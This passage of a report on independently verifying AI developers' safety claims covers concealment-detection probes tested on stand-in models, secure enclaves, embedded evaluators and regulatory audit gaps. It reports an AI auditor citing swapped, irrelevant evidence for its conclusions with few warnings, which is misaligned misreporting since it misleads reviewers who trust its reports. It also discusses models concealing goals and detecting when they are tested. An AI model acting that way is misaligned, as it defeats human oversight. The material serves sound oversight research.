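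Suppose the probe catches 100 of 200 concealing conversations on the stand-in at that threshold. If the true rate is the same in both models, the two results will differ by less than 10 percentage points about 95% of the time. The reviewer therefore predicts that the developer will catch between 80 and 120. The table shows four invented outcomes, and its last column gives the highest rate of concealment compatible with the developer's 10,000 conversations without an alarm.

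| Caught on the deployed model | Compared with the prediction | Concealment that the developer's report can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 104 of 200 | Within the range | About 6 in 10,000 |
| 170 of 200 | Above it | About 4 in 10,000 |
| 20 of 200 | Far below it | About 30 in 10,000 |
| 104 of 200, but 4 of 200 in a second set with conversations of ordinary length | Within the range, until length is controlled | About 150 in 10,000 |

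The result, 20, weakens the developer's case. The clean report is now consistent with five times as much concealment as the reviewer would have inferred from the stand-in, though this doesn't show that the deployed model conceals anything. The probe might do better at another layer, but the developer would need a fresh test set to show it, because with enough layers to choose from, one will do well on the old set by luck.

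The fourth outcome is worse, because the probe seems to respond mostly to length. A reviewer who had already found this confound on the stand-in would have predicted this outcome, and the developer couldn't dismiss the confound as a peculiarity of Qwen.

If the developer catches 170, more than expected, its report becomes stronger. But this also means the stand-in was a poor guide to the deployed model, so the reviewer should trust the stand-in's next prediction less.

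Paired tests of many methods would measure the correlation between results on the two models, which no experiment on the stand-in alone can do. Suppose 20 methods turned out in the same proportions as in the earlier example of related models, with 8 working on both, 4 on the deployed model only, 2 on the stand-in only, and 6 on neither. With so few methods, a correlation at least this strong would turn up about one time in twelve even if results on the two models were unrelated.

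The paired test measures whether the stand-in resembles the deployed model, so the reviewer need not assume it, but the test covers only concealment that a prompt produces. Cooney's team found that probes did much worse on lies that models had learned in training, so the developer should repeat the test on a copy of the deployed model that has been deliberately trained to conceal something. Concealment that arose in ordinary training would remain untested. The reviewer also has to trust the developer to run the right model and report the real scores.

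### Enclaves and mutual privacy

The developer doesn't want outsiders to have its activations, and the reviewer doesn't want the developer to have the test set. Bucknall and colleagues describe a privacy problem as a case where the model's owner or the evaluator needs information that the other wants to keep private. If this is true in both directions, the problem is *mutual*. Here the reviewer needs the activations, so there is a privacy problem. It may be mutual, because the developer wants to check that the reviewer stays within the agreed limits and may need the test set to do so.

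Evaluators have good reason to protect their tests. Bucknall and colleagues compare the situation to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected the official emissions test from details such as steering-wheel position and changed how they ran. An AI developer wouldn't need such a detector, since it usually knows when a test is happening.

A *secure enclave* can help with both parts of the problem. It is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator can't look into, and it can prove cryptographically which program it is running. The developer and the reviewer agree on the program, the developer loads the weights, the reviewer loads the test set, and only the agreed results come out.

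In August 2026 Google announced the first double-blind test of a proprietary model that it counts as frontier-class. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see their prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The organisation AVERI tested it with unreleased prompts from the benchmark group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts.

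This pilot was still a black-box test, because the evaluators sent prompts and collected responses. But the same setup would let a reviewer measure agreement between an open and a closed model without showing the developer the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would be a convenient model to start with, since the Meta study has already compared Gemini's attributions with those of several open models.

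Running the probe would require an enclave that also gives controlled access to activations. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave hosting, describes working with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on one that lets evaluators capture activations and steer the model but limits what data can leave. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar design. In the paper's assessment, the hardware is ready, but the software that would expose the internal signals still has to be built and validated.

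A probe is well suited to this because the reviewer needs only one score per conversation. For 400 conversations of 500 tokens each, that is 400 scores, whereas the activations at one layer of a model as wide as Llama 3.3 70B come to about 1.6 billion numbers and might help someone reconstruct part of the model.

Seth and Sankarapu have drafted a contract for a pilot of this kind. The developer would make a narrow claim, such as that the model reliably refuses detailed help with making bioweapons, and support it with a probe, a patching experiment, and a comparison showing that the direction or circuit emerged during safety training. An outside verifier would reproduce all three in an enclave, within a fixed compute limit of about one day on a high-end chip, and publish the outcome even if the reproduction failed. To pass, the probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95.

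This report's evidence shows two weaknesses in the contract. First, Seth and Sankarapu based the 0.95 pass mark on Apollo's deception probes, which were tested in Llama 3.3 70B, so the pass mark for a proprietary model comes from a stand-in. Second, the verifier would follow the developer's published code. Cooney's team found a faulty threshold in Apollo's released code, which an exact reproduction would have repeated. AUROC wouldn't have revealed the fault, because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

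Model size is another obstacle. Seth and Sankarapu think that enclaves can already handle probes on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that full patching experiments on models above about 400 billion are not yet practical. The paired test is therefore more realistic at present for the largest deployed models.

### Outsiders on the premises

A developer can also let outside researchers study the deployed model's internals. Goodfire's work on the internals of OpenAI's models is the closest public example, but its independence is questionable. *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, in The Information, reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire and that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with the startup several times in the summer of 2026. OpenAI has protocols for its assessors on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods,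 but a reviewer would still want a second opinion on a favourable finding from a company that the developer had considered buying.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI allows Apollo to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can find out what it was unable to check. Any reviewer should ask for such a term. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also proposes that evaluators set out to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. The paired test would fit well into such an arrangement. An embedded evaluator would run the code in place of the developer's staff, so the reviewer would have much less to take on trust.

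Embedded evaluators can also look at earlier versions of a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A paired test on the released model would miss such a problem for the same reason.

### What existing rules ask for

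The EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which according to Charnock and colleagues can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. They match these standards to their own access levels, and place black-box access under best practice. On that reading, a developer could meet the code without letting outsiders record the model's activations. Charnock and colleagues would reserve white-box access for cases such as a model with a large jump in capabilities, or one whose release depends on the evaluation.

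California's SB 53 requires less outside checking than SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Seth and Sankarapu write that SB 53 kept the earlier bill's focus on catastrophic risk but replaced its third-party safety determinations with disclosure and incident reports.

Seth and Sankarapu see this as part of a wider *audit gap*. For each of 21 laws, codes and policies, they compare the access needed to verify its safety claims with the access that independent verifiers routinely get. Behavioural tests can show that a model has some capability, or bound its bias, but can't rule out a hidden objective. They conclude that governments are asking for assurances that nobody outside the developer can check. They think controlled access could close the gap for the EU's rules on the most capable models, but that verifying claims under SB 53 would require access that verifiers don't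 have at any scale.

This rating depends partly on judgement, as they acknowledge, because they had to decide what access counts as routine. They excluded one-off arrangements, so OpenAI's recent pilots probably wouldn't change the rating. Even routine access can end. Ticong (2026) notes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the British institute Anthropic turned away in September had worked with the company before.

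Internal access may not close the gap, which is a harder problem for the argument. In *AuditBench*, the tools that used the model's internals found fewer hidden behaviours than the best black-box tools. Seth and Sankarapu accept that interpretability is not mature enough to settle such claims by itself. They say that if pilots showed that probes and patching do no better than good behavioural tests, they would change their minds and want governments to stop asking for assurances of this kind. Their position seems right, and it means that a law requiring white-box access would not by itself make a developer's clean result trustworthy.

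### Labelling evidence from another model

Until a developer agrees to a paired test, the reviewer's report will use internal evidence from one model to support a conclusion about another. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) shows how easily such evidence can mislead. Yoo had an AI auditor, Qwen 2.5 7B, write reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. The auditor received different packages of evidence, some of which included internal readings, such as sparse autoencoder features and logit lens outputs, taken from Gemma 2 2B as it processed the passage. In one condition, Yoo secretly replaced these readings with ones from a different passage.

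The auditor cited the wrong readings almost as freely as the right ones, with 9.65 citations per report compared with 10.13. Human reviewers then scored the reports from 1 to 5:

| Evidence given to the auditor | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage's text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 1.00 |
| Internal readings | 4.60 | 3.25 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 2.13 |
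| Internal readings from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 5.00 |

The design almost guarantees the 5.00, since readings from another passage can't support a claim about this one. It is more worrying that 39 of the 60 reports with swapped readings scored at least 4 for correctness and at least 4 for misuse. In those reports, the auditor had read the passage, reached a sound conclusion, and cited irrelevant evidence for it. Someone who checked only whether the conclusion was reasonable would have missed the problem. Only 3 of the 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak.

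The auditor was a small model, and Yoo did not test whether human auditors would make the same mistake. But if readers of a safety review already find it plausible that the deployed model rarely conceals things, they may similarly take a successful probe on Qwen as confirmation, even if the two models have little in common.

A caveat at the end of the report may not be enough to prevent this. Every item in Yoo's packages came with its source and caveats, and the auditor still cited the wrong items. It is safer to name the model in the finding itself, along with the linking assumption needed to extend the finding. The reviewer can also use Yoo's control by giving a colleague the same draft with results from a probe trained on shuffled labels. If the colleague reaches the same conclusion about the deployed model, the real results weren't supporting it.

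The invented probe's result would be better reported as "on gpt-oss-120b, the probe caught 100 of 200 conversations in which a prompt told the model to hide a goal; we have not measured this on the deployed model" than as "the method detects half of concealing conversations".
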